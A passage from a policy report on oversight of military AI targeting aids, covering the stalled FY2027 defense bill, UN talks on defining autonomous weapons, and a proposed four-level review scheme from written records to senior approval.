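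*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found in July that the House and Senate bills set different levels of oversight for autonomous systems, and that the Senate's had more than a dozen provisions on AI. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed the bill because of the war in Iran, and targeting software had little to do with the close vote. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before, also because of the war. The House had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification law before sending the bill to the Senate.

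The bill then stalled. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to add safeguards to the bill. No final text appears to be public as of early December 2026. The language on targeting may have changed since May, and negotiators could still drop it. The White House's order to update the directive does not depend on the bill, but the order does not require the Pentagon to cover decision support.

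### The talks at the United Nations

International negotiators have focused on weapons that act by themselves. The main forum is a group of government experts in Geneva, whose mandate covers "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to regulating decision support, though some governments and campaign groups had called for an international response. Blanchard and Bruun thought the subject might be taken up in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee or at a series of international summits on military AI, both of which have a wider scope than the Geneva group.

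The definition of autonomous weapons that the experts agreed on in 2026 largely follows the Pentagon's, so it leaves out programs that nominate targets for a person to approve. Delegates may still have discussed such programs that year, but a treaty based on the definition would not cover Lavender, as Abraham's sources describe it, unless negotiators added a separate provision.

### From a written record to senior review

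The levels of oversight below depend on how well users can check a program's output and how directly a mistake could kill someone. Each level would include the requirements of the levels above it in the table.

| Level | When it would apply | What it would require | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written record | The program only displays what people reported | A signed statement of its purpose and data, and of why it needs no further review | The map |
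| Testing | The program interprets information, but users can check each output in the time they have | Independent tests with realistic and deceptive cases, automatic retesting after each change, certified training | The image detector with an unhurried analyst |
| Conditional approval | Users can check only part of the basis, or only at a slow pace | Exercises with planted errors, evidence for and against each target, a minimum review time, usage records, a list of permitted uses | The planner; the image detector at a fast pace |
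| Senior review | Users cannot check the basis, and the output nominates people or goes straight to a weapon | Approval by named officials who can refuse, repeated after important changes, with later checks on who was killed | The ranker of people |

The missile defense system would stay under the directive's existing rules. Developers of targeting aids that are separate software do not now have to explain why the directive does not apply to them. The written record would require that explanation, which is a small but important change. Each record would take perhaps a day to write, and together the records would give inspectors a list of programs to sample.

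The military services could do most of the testing, with an outside office checking a portion of it. Senior officials would then review only a handful of programs. A retrained image detector could return to use the next morning if it passed its stored tests, including the images of buses. A commander who urgently needed a new planner could get temporary approval for one region and one kind of target, much as the sixth element of the House text describes.

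A program could also move between levels. Testing alone might be enough for the planner if its developers added the date of every label and a separate search for contrary evidence, and officers then caught most of the planted errors. The planner would need senior review if a headquarters connected it to artillery and cut review time to 30 seconds. The ranker of people might never pass senior review as a source of nominations, but officials could still let it suggest people for analysts to investigate.

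The minimum review time would be the hardest requirement to enforce during a war, because the commander responsible for protecting it also wants the target list cleared quickly. The usage records should therefore go to someone outside that command with the authority to suspend the program without the commander's consent.
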